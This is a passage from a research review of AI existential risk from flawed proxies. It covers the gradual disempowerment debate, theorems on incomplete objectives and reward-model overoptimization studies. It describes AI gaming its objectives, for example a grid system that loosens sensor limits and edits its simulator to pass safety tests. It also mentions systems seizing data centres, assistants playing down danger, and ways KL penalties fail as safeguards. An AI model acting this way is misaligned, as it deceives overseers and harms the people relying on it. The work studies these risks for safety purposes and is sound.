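Kulveit thought this treated culture too much as a market. Economists usually take consumers' wants as given, but culture largely determines those wants, so whoever produces most of the culture also shapes the demand for it. He said that anonymous accounts run by people in India and Pakistan with almost no economic power often influence right-wing discussion on American Twitter, and even the views of Elon Musk, who is more than ten million times as rich. Davidson replied that people will own the machines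 that make the culture. But an owner may be a shareholder in a company that competes to produce the most clickable material, and may never look at what the company makes.

This part of the argument is the closest to the proxies in the rest of this report. Clicks and viewing time measure attention, and a company can increase both with material that leaves its audience worse off. It is much less certain that this could make people give up power. One commenter suggested that there might be a limit to how engaging content can be. If groups that favour human control paid for 1 percent of all content and their opponents paid for the other 99 percent, both sides' content might still be about equally entertaining, and people might prefer the side that supports them. Both this suggestion and the opposite assumption, that persuasion keeps improving in proportion to the money spent on it, are speculative.

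Another co-author objected that Davidson had judged each domain in isolation. Davidson had asked why three domains that start out in fairly good shape would not keep each other that way. The co-author thought the most worrying path begins when people come to believe that handing power to AI as quickly as possible is good, and economic and political changes follow. Davidson conceded that ordinary economic competition could produce such a cultural shift even if people were still rich, but he still thought the result would be harmful only if people handed power to AI that did not serve them well enough.

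### Formal power and the meaning of "aligned"

Davidson's third objection was that he could not see how the few dozen people who run the leading countries and AI companies would lose power. He accepted that governments may neglect citizens whose labour they no longer need. But these leaders already hold their positions, have every reason to keep them, and could ask a truthful AI what their present course will lead to.

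Kulveit thinks this overestimates how much such people control even now. Presidents and chief executives often serve their institutions more than they direct them, and lose their jobs if they don't. Britain's tax authority still collects money in the King's name. In about the 13th century, when its earliest predecessors collected customs, the monarch had a real say in what they charged and could spend the proceeds. The King now has neither power.

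The example is weaker than it looks because, as a commenter pointed out, English kings did not lose their power quietly and gradually. Parliament's side executed Charles I, others overthrew James II, and later monarchs gave way partly because they knew what had happened to them and to Louis XVI of France. The power also went to other people who wanted it. If no AI system seeks power, the rivals must be someone else, most obviously humans. The same commenter saw some truth in a gentler version, since aristocrats read Voltaire and some of them sincerely changed their minds.

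Kulveit then asked whose wishes a government's AI systems would carry out. If they serve the state as an institution, officials might end up approving whatever the systems propose. If they serve one person, such as the president, the country becomes a personal dictatorship, which its institutions and citizens would resist. Davidson asked why officials in the first case would not notice the problem and change the systems' goals, and why an AI that really served the state would not pursue the state's formal purposes, which include protecting the people.

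Much of the disagreement is about what "aligned" means. Davidson wrote that the convincing versions of the argument either need misaligned AI or end with power in a few human hands. Kulveit answered that this depends on the standard of alignment. By a common, modest standard, an AI is aligned if it does what its developer wants and approves, and settles conflicts between the developer's wishes in a way that is not egregiously bad. Kulveit thinks gradual disempowerment can happen to a society full of such systems. By a far more demanding standard, an aligned AI would do what humanity as a whole would want after learning more and thinking longer. Such an AI would prevent the problem more or less by definition, and Kulveit agreed that any disempowerment would involve misalignment by this standard. Davidson said that even under the modest standard, he would be much less worried about gradual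 disempowerment than about power-seeking AI.

A reader asked whether the systems in Christiano's two stories would fail the modest standard. Those in the story of the patched reward functions clearly would, since no developer approves of machines that seize data centres. The slow-failure story is harder to judge, because a company that asks for higher profit and gets it has what it wanted, even if its customers and the wider society do not. Davidson compared the slow-failure story to the one version of gradual disempowerment he found distinctive, in which AI is somewhat misaligned but does not seek power. He thought this version was possibly plausible but doubted that AI would stay in that halfway state.

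Davidson also tried to make the strongest case for it he could. In his scenario, around twenty leading AI companies compete, as do hundreds of firms that adapt their models. People who let AI spend some of their resources on its own worthless projects get ahead of neighbours who refuse, and they adopt beliefs that justify what they have done. Customers prefer assistants that play down the danger, so developers sell fewer truthful ones. A cautious minority keeps its savings, but its share of total wealth shrinks. Eventually, anyone who wants to compete has to use systems that give them a tiny amount of value and divert more than 99 percent of the resources to things no human cares about. Davidson called this scenario coherent but thought such large cultural changes unlikely, partly because culture often changes when older generations die, and in this future they might not die.

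### Power for a few instead

Greenblatt accepts that AI could take power away from most people, but he doubts that it would take power from everyone if developers can align systems with individual people at little extra cost. Shareholders, board members and officials want to keep their positions, and each could have a capable AI representative to look after their interests. Good representation would be cheap, so anyone who holds resources could copy whatever strategies work for others and keep roughly the same share of the world's total. AI safety researchers call this idea *strategy-stealing*, and it does not require people to cooperate. Even if machines make all of an organization's decisions, Greenblatt thinks the important question is who ultimately gets to spend its profits.

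He therefore considers it more likely that misaligned AI systems would seek power, or that a small number of people would use AI to seize it. In *The best approaches for mitigating “the intelligence curse” (or gradual disempowerment)* he also doubts that the loss of valuable labour would by itself cause huge numbers of deaths. Another critic of the paper thought its feedback loops would be weak if developers can prevent AI systems from lying grossly or tampering with measurements, if no powerful society gives productive AI systems strong property rights before it can trust them, and if no global war breaks out in which people are willing to risk everything. This critic thought that if any of these conditions failed, the result could be catastrophic in many more ways than the paper describes.

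Strategy-stealing works only if the representatives are roughly equal. A citizen with one modest assistant is at a disadvantage against a government that runs tens of thousands of better ones, and the government may simply convince the assistant of whatever it wants. In the comments on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Duvenaud compared the situation to that of monkeys living in a valuable forest beside a human city. Some of the monkeys have honest human advocates, but other humans care only about growth, and companies and the government keep bidding for the land or taxing it. The advocates can see what is happening but still lose influence, because they cannot create wealth as fast as people with no monkeys to look after. Even monkeys with index funds eventually have to sell their land, and then they run out of money paying rent.

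In reply to a similar comparison, Davidson pointed out that no part of the human economy exists to supply monkeys, whereas an AI economy would begin with human owners and customers. The comparison shows that honest representation does not guarantee a stable share, but it gives little indication of how fast people would lose theirs.

Greenblatt's prediction is not reassuring, because permanent rule by a handful of people could still waste most of humanity's potential. But if those people planned their rule, the cause would be their decision, not the optimization of a proxy. Davidson described an intermediate case, in which an elite never tries to seize power but lets everyone else lose it through markets and cultural change. He found this more convincing than the disempowerment of all humans, and it is closer to a proxy failure than a coup is.

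### Honest advisers in an arms race

Suppose two rival countries are each handing more and more military and economic decisions to AI. The leaders of both have truthful AI advisers, who warn that if this continues, nobody in either country will control the outcome.

Davidson expects the leaders to stop. Cooperation is easier to sustain among a few leaders who deal with each other repeatedly, because each can punish the others later for breaking a promise. Their advisers can help them work out a deal. In the worst case, the leaders could wait in bunkers while their machines fought, then take control of whatever the machines had won.

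Duvenaud agreed that truthful advisers might be enough, but asked why today's leaders so often appoint bad advisers or ignore good ones. He was unsure whether problems like arms races get easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter together. More sophisticated diplomats might race to make threats they cannot take back. The less sophisticated side might refuse a complicated power-sharing agreement for fear of losing in the end anyway. A co-author added that there is no obviously correct way to divide the gains from a deal. Leaders might also knowingly accept a hundred years of wealth and power, with the machines taking over afterwards.

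Davidson raises the most concrete obstacle while trying to argue the other side. Before one country's AI can certify that the other country's AI will keep an agreement, it has to inspect that AI's training data and code. The other country will refuse, because the inspecting AI hasn't been verified either and might pass on what it learns. Truthful advisers could explain this problem to their leaders and still be unable to solve it.

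The argument then depends on how much keeping people in charge weakens a group against its competitors. A defender of the paper proposed a small model in which two groups of people and AI compete, and the group that is stronger after a week survives. The people in group A ask their AI only for as much power as possible, while those in group B also insist on remaining in control. The defender predicted that group A would survive but that its people would no longer be in power.

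Greenblatt changed the model so that B might start anywhere from three months behind to three months ahead, with every value equally likely. If alignment is solved, B's AI can compete exactly as A's does and leave only the final use of the winnings to people. B then keeps nearly its original one-half chance of winning. If alignment is not solved, B might delay for a month to work on safety, with a 50 percent chance of success. It would have to start more than a month ahead to win, which is true for two months out of the six-month range, so its overall chance is

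2/6 × 1/2 = 1/6.

That loss is a third of B's original chance, which is large, but it happens only once. Greenblatt thought this was the main difference between him and his opponent, who expected the losses to continue indefinitely. Continuing losses compound, so a country that lost 2 percent of its relative strength every year by keeping its AI under control would have half of it left after about 34 years. Greenblatt added that if B loses because A raced ahead with misaligned systems, the cause is misaligned AI, and he would not call the result gradual disempowerment.

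The case partly supports both sides. Kulveit and Duvenaud have good reasons to think that honest advice would not end the race. But a race can end with one side's leaders still in charge, so to show that everyone loses, they also need to show that keeping humans in control is a lasting disadvantage. It might well be one if nobody can ever fully verify that an AI system is loyal, since careful countries would have to keep running checks that careless ones skip. The paper does not measure this disadvantage, and Duvenaud admitted to Wiblin that he has no "slam-dunk story" for how people would fail to keep even a small income forever.

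### Many small harms and a final shock

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) describes another slow route to catastrophe. Under her *accumulative* hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up and weaken society's resilience until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. She contrasts this with what she calls the *decisive* hypothesis, under which a very powerful AI causes one abrupt event that kills humanity or permanently ruins its prospects.

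She has in mind familiar harms, such as manipulation, false information, cyberattacks, mass surveillance, discrimination and job losses. None of them is existential alone, but they can make each other worse. Suppose false content has destroyed trust in official announcements, automated trading has made banks fragile, and a cyberattack then cuts the power in several large cities. People ignore emergency instructions and empty their accounts, and the government cannot restore order. In a healthier society, the same attack might have caused only about a week of disruption.

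Kasirzadeh and Kulveit both expect gradual damage, but they describe quite different societies just before the catastrophe. In Kulveit's account, gradual disempowerment, the economy may be growing faster than ever but has less and less to do with people, and no final shock is needed. In Kasirzadeh's accumulative account, institutions are failing at their ordinary jobs, and a modest shock can bring them down. This account also doesn't require AI that can replace most workers. Petr Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes both accounts and says both assume that technological progress will continue uninterrupted.

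Flawed proxies cause only some of the damage on Kasirzadeh's list. A recommendation system that spreads falsehoods because they attract clicks is a clear case of proxy failure. But attackers who use AI to break into a power grid are pursuing their own aims, and a government that builds a surveillance system may want exactly what it gets. So even if harms could accumulate into a catastrophe, proxies alone might not cause it. The accumulative argument is more useful for showing that a proxy failure too small to end civilization could leave it less able to survive something else.

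## When maximizing an incomplete objective makes things worse

A recommendation system that spreads falsehoods to win clicks does harm because clicks don't measure whether content is true. But nearly every proxy leaves something out, and most do no great damage, so the first premise, the gap, needs an account of when an omission matters. Stuart Russell, Critch's co-author on *TASRA*, gave a general reason for concern in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). If a system can affect many variables but its objective depends on only some of them, it will often push the others to extreme values, and one of those may be something people care about. He compared this to the story of King Midas, in which "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want".

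### Why the omitted features fall

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a result of this kind in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a state of the world is a list of numbers, one for each feature that people care about, such as health, safety or leisure. More of any feature is better, other things being equal. Resources are limited, so a state s is feasible only if c(s) ≤ 0, where c is a function that rises with every feature. Each feature also has a lower bound. The true objective, u, depends on all the features, but the proxy depends on only some. The AI system is a black box that keeps changing the world until the proxy is as high as possible.

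If this process settles on a final state, every omitted feature is at its lower bound there. Suppose one omitted feature, such as leisure, were still above its minimum. The system could reduce leisure slightly without lowering the proxy, because the proxy does not depend on leisure. This would free some resources, because every feature uses them, and the system could spend them on a feature that the proxy does count. That would raise the proxy, so the state could not have been final. The system would reduce leisure because it had another use for the resources, even if it had no hostility to leisure.

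Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a system that recommends content online. It affects ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the true objective is the sum of the four. Because users have limited attention, the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. Community well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers use revenue plus engagement quality as their proxy. Suppose revenue and engagement quality start at 1 each and the other two at 7 each, for a total of 16. As the system steadily shifts resources toward revenue and engagement quality, the total first rises to 20, when all four values equal 5, and then falls. If no value can drop below zero, the system ends with about 7.1 each for revenue and engagement quality and zero for diversity and well-being. The total is then about 14.1, lower than at the start, even though the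 proxy rose throughout.

The theorem alone does not show that maximizing a proxy is harmful. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that driving the omitted features to their minimum "may not even be suboptimal", because some features may be worth giving up.

### Better or worse than doing nothing

Neth shows with a smaller example how much depends on the starting point. People care about two features, happiness (x) and beauty (y), and the value of a state is x + y. Neither feature can fall below zero, and resources limit them to

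2^x + 2^y ≤ 20.

Suppose a state's value is x + y, where y is beauty, neither feature can be negative, and resources limit 2^x + 2^y to at most 20. Each extra unit of a feature uses twice as many resources as the one before, so the best possible state balances the two, with x and y at about 3.32 each and a total value of 6.64. Because beauty is hard to measure, the proxy is x alone. Maximizing it pushes y down to zero. Since 2^0 = 1, that leaves 2^x = 19, so x and the total value are both about 4.25.

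Value falls from 6 to 4.25 if the world starts at (3, 3), but rises from 4 to 4.25 if it starts at (2, 2). The system, the proxy and the final state are the same in both cases, but a world that was already using its resources well ends up worse off, while a poorer one gains slightly. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* similarly concludes that optimizing a proxy more strongly does not always reduce the thing people want, and that the effect depends on the measure, the available choices and the environment.

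Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell looked for a condition that would guarantee harm, and proposed one that Neth calls *Compactness*. For any level of value v, the set of states with

u(s) ≥ v and c(s) ≤ 0

must be compact, which here means that it includes its own boundary and does not stretch out forever in any direction. Loosely, anyone who changes the world far enough in one direction ends up with something unaffordable or something worse than v. This tends to hold when each further unit of a feature adds less value for what it costs. It fails if value is x + 2y, the limit is x + y ≤ 5 and the proxy is y. Every unit of x that the system gives up then buys a unit of y worth twice as much, so the trade never turns bad, and maximizing the proxy also maximizes value.

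Under Compactness, maximizing any incomplete proxy eventually lowers true value to any given level, provided that an omitted feature can fall far enough. Neth thinks this proviso makes Compactness too weak a condition. His example satisfies it, yet maximizing the proxy from (2, 2) makes things better, because beauty cannot fall below zero and so the losses are limited. The theorem therefore shows that maximizing a proxy would be terrible if the lower bounds were low enough, but they may not be.

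Neth also finds Compactness too strong, because it excludes every true objective that has a lower bound. If value can never fall below some v, then every feasible state has at least that value, and the set of feasible states is unbounded because features can be lowered without limit. To show that this exclusion is unreasonable, Neth puts x + y through an S-shaped function, 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), which squeezes all values between 0 and 1 without changing which states are better than which. Maximizing the proxy still leads to the same disappointing corner as before, but Compactness no longer holds. The original theorem would also not apply to the true objective of someone who believes that nothing could be worse than extinction, because that objective has a lower bound.

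Neth offers two replacements. In both, S is the set of states that respect the cost limit and the lower bounds, s(k) is the value of feature k in state s, and b(k) is that feature's lower bound. *Minimal Balance* requires that

if s maximizes u over S, then s(k) > b(k) for some omitted feature k.

The condition is that the best possible world has more than the bare minimum of at least one feature the proxy ignores. Maximizing the proxy leaves all of those features at the bare minimum, so it cannot lead to the best possible world if the condition holds. Neth supports the condition by imagining the features as people bargaining over a fixed stock of resources. A good bargain would give something to at least one of the people who had no representative.

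*Actual Balance* compares the outcome with the present state, s₀. It requires that, for some omitted feature k,

s₀(k) > b(k), and u(s₀) > u(s) for every s in S with s(k) = b(k).

Maximizing the proxy ends up worse than doing nothing if the world now has more than the minimum of some omitted feature and no possible world with the minimum of that feature would be as good as the present one. This condition holds at (3, 3), because no possible state without beauty is worth more than 4.25, but it fails at (2, 2).

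Actual Balance comes close to assuming what it is meant to establish. The theorem shows that the omitted feature will end up at its minimum, and Actual Balance adds that nothing could make up for that. The remaining question is empirical, whether the proxy leaves out something this important. Neth thinks it often does, because the present state of things is at least somewhat well rounded. In a university department, no number of extra papers would make up for papers with no significance. Oxygen, which Critch's automated firms use up, is an even clearer example.

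Neither condition gives the size of the loss. Actual Balance depends only on the order in which people rank states, which Neth counts as an advantage because philosophers who doubt that value comes in exact amounts can still accept it. But the order alone cannot distinguish a nuisance from a disaster, so Neth introduces two measures of the loss. *Ideal proxy loss* is the value of the best possible state minus the value of the state where the proxy is highest. In the example it is about 2.4, and it is worth giving up any smaller amount of value to find and pursue the true objective instead. *Actual proxy loss* is the value of the starting state minus the value of the state where the proxy is highest. It is 1.75 from (3, 3) and −0.25 from (2, 2).

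An existential catastrophe that people survive is mainly an ideal loss, because humanity loses most of what it could have had. This can happen even if society becomes richer than it is today, as in Christiano's slow failure. So a negative actual loss is not enough to show that a proxy is safe, and a positive actual loss, such as the one at (3, 3), may be far too small to be existential.

### What the theorems leave out

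The results describe where optimization ends, but they don't show how fast it gets there or how strongly the system has to optimize first. Neth concedes that someone could reply, with Keynes, that "in the long run we are all dead", but thinks it would be foolish to count on dying before the proxies fail.

The model also leaves out uncertainty. Neth sketches a way to add it by letting each number stand for the expected amount of a feature instead of the actual amount. The theorem about omitted features still holds, but this version doesn't account for how risks combine, so a plan under which food and medicine run out together looks the same as one under which they run out at different times.

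Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) treat uncertainty more fully in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. In their model, designers write an objective without knowing what environment the system will face. The system then learns about the environment and does whatever scores highest. They place the threshold for catastrophe between two baseline outcomes. In the first, the system acts with no knowledge of the world or of what people want, like an untrained robot that falls over and lies there. In the second, a highly capable system pursues an arbitrary goal, which could mean rearranging the world into something unrecognizable.

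They then calculate how much information about people's wishes the objective has to contain to keep the result above that threshold:

bits needed ≥ D / p.

Here p is the best chance a capable system has of bringing about any one outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. D is larger when pursuing an arbitrary goal rarely ends acceptably, and it roughly corresponds to the information needed to pick out one safe outcome. Any single outcome will probably be out of reach, so the designers also have to specify backups, and dividing by p accounts for them. For a system that writes and runs a company's software, Marklund and colleagues suggest that one outcome might take terabytes to describe and that the designers might need millions or billions of backups.

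That would make a safe objective practically impossible, but the calculation assumes that learning whether one outcome is good reveals nothing about any other. People's preferences are much more regular than that. Anyone who knows that a town hated one blackout can guess how it would feel about thousands of others. Marklund and colleagues also argue that the number of backups could stay just as large if outcomes fell into groups of equally good outcomes. But they assume that the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable. This is hard to believe of a broad group such as "the lights stay on and nobody gets hurt", which a competent operator can nearly always achieve in one way or another.

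In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, only one force changes the world. In reality, other people and unrelated events also affect the omitted features, and Neth accepts that a system with too little control might never drive them to their minimum. He thinks it unwise to rely on this, since outside events could just as well push the world into conditions where the proxy fails. Other organizations may help more than chance does, because one may target a feature that another ignores. For example, parents and doctors pay attention to children's sleep, which a video company may not measure. But this doesn't protect features that nobody can track, which are the main concern in the slow failure.

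The most important omission may be features that rise along with the proxy. The proof assumes that more of anything always uses up resources. But a factory with healthier workers often produces more, so an owner who cares only about output has a reason to keep them healthy. Letting their health decline would free no resources for the owner to spend, so that step of the proof fails. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al.) argues that institutions have served people largely because they needed people. If machines did all the work, keeping the workers healthy would only cost the factory money, and the proof would apply. The theorem may therefore describe a highly automated economy better than today's.

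### Counting everything and still getting it wrong

A proxy that includes every feature can still lead to very bad results if it gives them the wrong weights. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, study proxies that rise with everything people care about but trade one thing against another at the wrong rate. In their example, an AI system runs a restaurant, and its objective includes both the number of meals served and customers' satisfaction. With a fixed budget, it can make a few excellent meals or many poor ones. With some weights, it will give up satisfaction entirely to serve more meals, even though satisfaction is part of its objective.

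Cross and colleagues prove that the worst outcome such a proxy can produce is the worst *efficient* state, meaning a state in which no feature can rise without another falling. Wrong weights alone could therefore cause an existential catastrophe only if some efficient state is catastrophic. A world with the highest possible industrial output and no living people might be such a state.

The error in the weights may have to be large, however. In Neth's example, a proxy of 3x + y gives happiness three times its proper weight. Maximizing it leads to about (3.91, 2.32), which has a value of 6.23, slightly below the best possible 6.64 but above the 6 from staying at the starting point (3, 3). The weight on happiness has to reach 19 before beauty falls to zero. The example shows that including a feature, even with a poor weight, can prevent most of the damage. It does not show that wrong weights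 are generally harmless, because a much smaller error could be enough under a different resource limit.

Cross and colleagues also consider a proxy that agrees with the true objective almost everywhere. For example, if a rail system has four possible switch settings, a proxy might value three correctly but rate the fourth, which makes two trains collide, as the best. In a continuous version of the model, they prove that such a proxy exists no matter how closely training makes the two objectives agree on typical cases. The proof adds a narrow spike to the proxy at the worst possible state, which gives that state the top score. Tests that sample typical states will almost never land on the spike, but a strong enough optimizer will find it.

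They call this construction "not particularly natural", and they prove only that catastrophic proxies exist, without estimating how likely training is to produce one. The result also requires that the proxy can be very wrong in rare states. If its error were never more than ε in any state, maximizing it would lead to a state worth at most 2ε less than the best one. This is because the final state scores at least as high as the best state, and at worst its score is ε too high and the best state's score is ε too low. *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic*, an informal account of the same research, acknowledges that a limit on the error in every state would exclude the worst proxies, but expresses doubt that anyone could guarantee one. Checking a proxy in ordinary use gives some evidence about its average error but much less about its largest error.

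### How bad the lowest value is

Whether an omission is existential depends on what the omitted feature's lowest value means for people. The lowest value of leisure might be a life without weekends, which would be miserable but not existential, while the lowest value of the human population is zero, which is extinction. Marklund and colleagues give an example that falls in between. A system that runs an electricity grid is scored on the number of outages and on whether its code passes simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the system loosens the sensor limits that trigger them and edits the simulator so that its code still passes. This could cause a catastrophic blackout, but a country can normally recover from one. Marklund and colleagues also observe that most known cases of AI systems exploiting flaws in their objectives have been benign.

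Some proxies leave out human survival entirely. A system scored on how few crimes are reported would get a perfect score in an empty city. Other proxies protect survival indirectly. A company that maximizes the time people spend watching videos needs living viewers, as long as machines don't count as viewers, but it doesn't need those viewers to be free or well informed. Average life satisfaction protects survival less, because the average could be very high even if only a few people were left.

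Christiano thought developers could probably also add survival to the proxy on purpose, by having people rate videos of the results. In the comments on *What failure looks like*, he added that the videos would still look fine after things had gone badly wrong, and that seeing the problem would require understanding facts too complicated for humans. He thought the only reason to worry about an AI killing everyone was that training might produce a system with aims other than those it was trained on. If he is right, the vital feature that proxies omit is people's influence over their future, and the catastrophe to fear from proxies alone is disempowerment.

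Donald Hobson was more pessimistic in the comments on *Clarifying “What failure looks like”* (Clarke, 2020). He thought that optimizing most easily measured goals hard enough would end with the universe full of molecular smiley faces, meaning that the system would turn everything into whatever satisfies the measure. He gave the example of an AI system for law enforcement, and saw no sharp line between education programmes, cuts in lead pollution and using nanotechnology to rewire people's brains. His argument depends on the words "hard enough", because a police department with better software is very far from being able to rewire brains. Protecting people's survival may also not protect much else, since people whose brains had been rewired to obey the law would still be alive.

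Six years before *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit gave a reason for "careful optimism" in the comments on Christiano's essay. He suggested that human values might be a complicated combination of easily measured goals and detailed models of how the world works. Suppose a parent wants a child to be fed, warm, free of pain and often laughing, all of which are fairly easy to observe. Much of the sophistication in the parent's care might then come from knowledge, such as that a painful vaccination now prevents a serious illness later. An AI system with simple measures and an excellent understanding of the world could represent such values well, and it might be able to work out for itself some features that seem to be missing from its objective.

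Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, raised a related doubt in *But exactly how complex and fragile?*. In many arguments that human values are fragile, a person writes the values down and forgets one. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's examples, leaving out boredom produces a future that repeats itself endlessly, and leaving out consciousness produces one that means nothing to anyone. Grace compared this to describing a face in writing, which produces a poor likeness, while a system that learns from many examples can produce a very good one. She expected learned values to be much closer to the real ones as well, though not exactly right.

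Both arguments explain how a system could have accurate information about what people want better than they explain why anyone would make it pursue that. A video company may score its system on viewing time even if the system has accurate information about viewers' need for sleep. Kulveit's suggestion also fits some values better than others. Food and warmth are easy to measure, but it is hard to see what simple measurement would show whether people still have a real say in how their society develops. Kulveit wrote that he did not know whether his suggestion was true, and that even a proxy that represented human values well might stop doing so as systems grew and changed.

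## How much optimization a catastrophe would take

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem describes a search that continues until it can't raise the proxy any further. Real searches stop long before that, so the theorem leaves the second premise, strength, untested. Testing it requires a way to measure how far a search has gone and an estimate of how far it can go before the true objective starts to get worse.

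### A unit for optimization pressure

Researchers usually measure optimization pressure by *KL divergence*. It compares how often each outcome x occurs after optimization, P(x), with how often it occurred before, Q(x):

KL = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x)).

The result is zero if nothing has changed, and large if the optimized system often does things the original almost never did. With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*, which is about 1.44 bits.

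The simplest optimizer is best-of-n sampling. A language model writes n answers to a question, a reward model scores them, and the user sees only the answer with the highest score. This moves the distribution of answers by

ln n − (n − 1)/n

nats, which is about 1.8 for 16 samples, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10 for 60,000. At these larger sizes, ten times as many samples add only about 2.3 nats.

The number of nats also limits how much optimization can raise the probability of a rare behaviour. If the original system does something with probability q, then an optimized system that does it every time has moved by at least ln(1/q) nats. So 10 nats can make a behaviour routine only if the original system already showed it at least once in about 22,000 tries. If a catastrophe required a plan that the original system would produce once in 10^100 tries, making that plan routine would take at least 230 nats,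 and nobody could find it by picking the best of any practical number of samples.

But small shifts add up over a long series of actions. An agent that shifts each of 10,000 decisions by a twentieth of a nat has moved 500 nats in total, although each decision looks almost normal. Training can also move a system much further than sampling can. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts a model toward higher scores, used far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to achieve the same improvement. They warned against using this measure to compare different methods. Some changes add many nats without affecting anything that matters, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially, so no single number of nats makes every system dangerous.

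### Where the true score peaks

Gao and colleagues ran the experiments that most later work starts from. Human ratings were too expensive for what they wanted to measure, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the humans. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller reward models on those labels, optimized language models against the smaller ones, and kept track of the gold score. It rose at first and then fell, which they called *overoptimization*. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the gold score R:

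best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d).

Here α reflects how much optimization helps at the start, and β reflects how quickly the proxy's errors reduce the gain. The researchers chose the first formula using data from up to 1,000 samples, then tested its predictions on up to 60,000.

Under the first formula, the gold score returns to its starting level at twice the distance of its peak, which means four times as many nats. Under the second, it takes about 7.4 times as many nats as the peak. A developer who slightly overshoots the peak therefore still has a better system than before optimization. Much further out, the score falls without limit under both formulas, but these are curves fitted to data, and the data don't show that they hold that far out.

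Larger reward models had smaller values of β, and more training data also improved the gold score. More surprisingly, a language model with 6 billion parameters reached its peak gold score at almost the same KL divergence as one with 1.2 billion. The larger model did not exploit the proxy any sooner, although two sizes are too few to establish a trend. The gold model only stands in for people, so the experiments could not detect an important kind of error, in which people would rate an answer highly even though it would serve them badly.

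Later work has found similar curves for training methods that skip the reward model and adjust the language model directly to people's choices between answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula fits these methods too, with GPT-4's judgements as a stand-in for the true objective. A quadratic curve in d fitted about equally well, so the exact shape is uncertain.

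Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the same pattern in small simulated worlds, such as grids and branching trees, where they could calculate the true reward exactly. In 19.3 percent of about 30,000 cases, the true reward rose and then fell as the pressure increased. That share depends on the worlds and proxies they sampled, so it is not an estimate for real systems, but it shows that an imperfect proxy need not produce a decline. They also explain why declines can be sudden. The possible behaviours form a many-sided solid, and training moves the system toward one of its corners. A proxy close to the true reward may lead to the same corner as the true reward, but one that differs by more than a critical threshold leads to a different corner. If designers know the most that the proxy could differ from the true reward, they can calculate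 when to stop training to avoid the decline.

The newest of these studies examines how the safe amount of optimization depends on the data behind the proxy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, consider a reward model trained on M comparisons between answers and a system that may move by at most K nats. They prove that the average gain in true quality cannot exceed

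σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ measures how much the quality of answers varies and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. With 300,000 comparisons, the second term in the braces is at most about 13 nats, so that is the most pressure worth applying. More data raises this limit very slowly. When Aouad and colleagues increased the data from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the best achievable gold score grew roughly in line with √(ln M), which rises only from 2.5 to 3.6 over that range.

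Their proof uses an ideal proxy, which scores each answer at its expected true quality given the data. Answers selected with this proxy are, on average, exactly as good as their scores, so extra optimization is wasted but does no damage. If their mathematical model is a fair guide, the declines that Gao and colleagues saw came from reward models that gave high scores to unfamiliar answers, for which the data provided very little evidence.

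### Why rare, very large errors matter

A simple model separates the cases in which more optimization keeps helping from those in which it stops. Let the proxy score U be the sum of the true value V and an error X, and suppose that V and X are independent, normally distributed and zero on average. The expected true value of a candidate with score u is then

u × Var(V)/(Var(V) + Var(X)),

where Var, the variance, measures how widely a quantity spreads. If the two variances are equal, a candidate that scores 10 has an expected value of 5, and one that scores 100 has an expected value of 50. Half of every score is luck. Gao and colleagues pointed out that regressional Goodhart of this kind cannot explain their results, because it never produces a decline.

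The result is different if the error is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of very large errors shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Suppose V is still normal with a variance of 1, but the error exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for every x above 1. A candidate could score above 20 because its true value is above 10, a chance of less than one in 10^23, or because its error is above 20, a chance of one in 8,000. Nearly all the candidates above 20 therefore score that high because of their errors, and their average true value is only about 0.15. For candidates above 100, it is about 0.03. Stricter selection favors bigger errors and leaves the true value close to what a random choice would have given.

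*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves general versions of both results. If value and error are independent and the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the value's, the expected value of the selected candidates falls back to the ordinary average as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is light enough and the value has no upper limit, the expected value grows without limit.

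They also showed that a common safeguard can fail. Developers often penalize a language model during training for moving too far from its original behaviour, as measured by KL divergence. With heavy-tailed errors, a system can raise its average score by any amount while barely moving. In the example above, suppose a system behaves normally except that once in 100,000 times it picks an outcome whose error exceeds a million. Its average score rises by about 15 and its average true value stays the same, but it has moved by only about 0.0003 nats, compared with 1.8 for choosing the best of 16 samples. A limit on KL divergence is therefore poor protection wherever one action in 100,000 could do irreversible damage.

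Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, which did not seem to have this problem. They scored tens of thousands of texts with the models and found distributions that looked light-tailed, with one ambiguous case. They also searched for texts with unusually high scores. The best one they found was so improbable that a language model that produced it 1 percent of the time would have moved by about 13 nats and raised its average score by only about 0.02. However, the search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, and light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but do not prove them.

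Other proxies are more worrying. Financial returns are known to be heavy-tailed, so the theorem's warning applies to a trading system scored on profit. Engineers could remove the tail by capping the score, but the cap would introduce another error, because a large loss and a ruinous one would get the same score.

### From a lost gain to real harm

In these theorems, Kwa and colleagues use "catastrophic" narrowly, for cases in which optimizing the proxy ends up no better than not optimizing at all. This is El-Mhamdi and Hoang's weak law, and no number of failures of this kind would amount to extinction.

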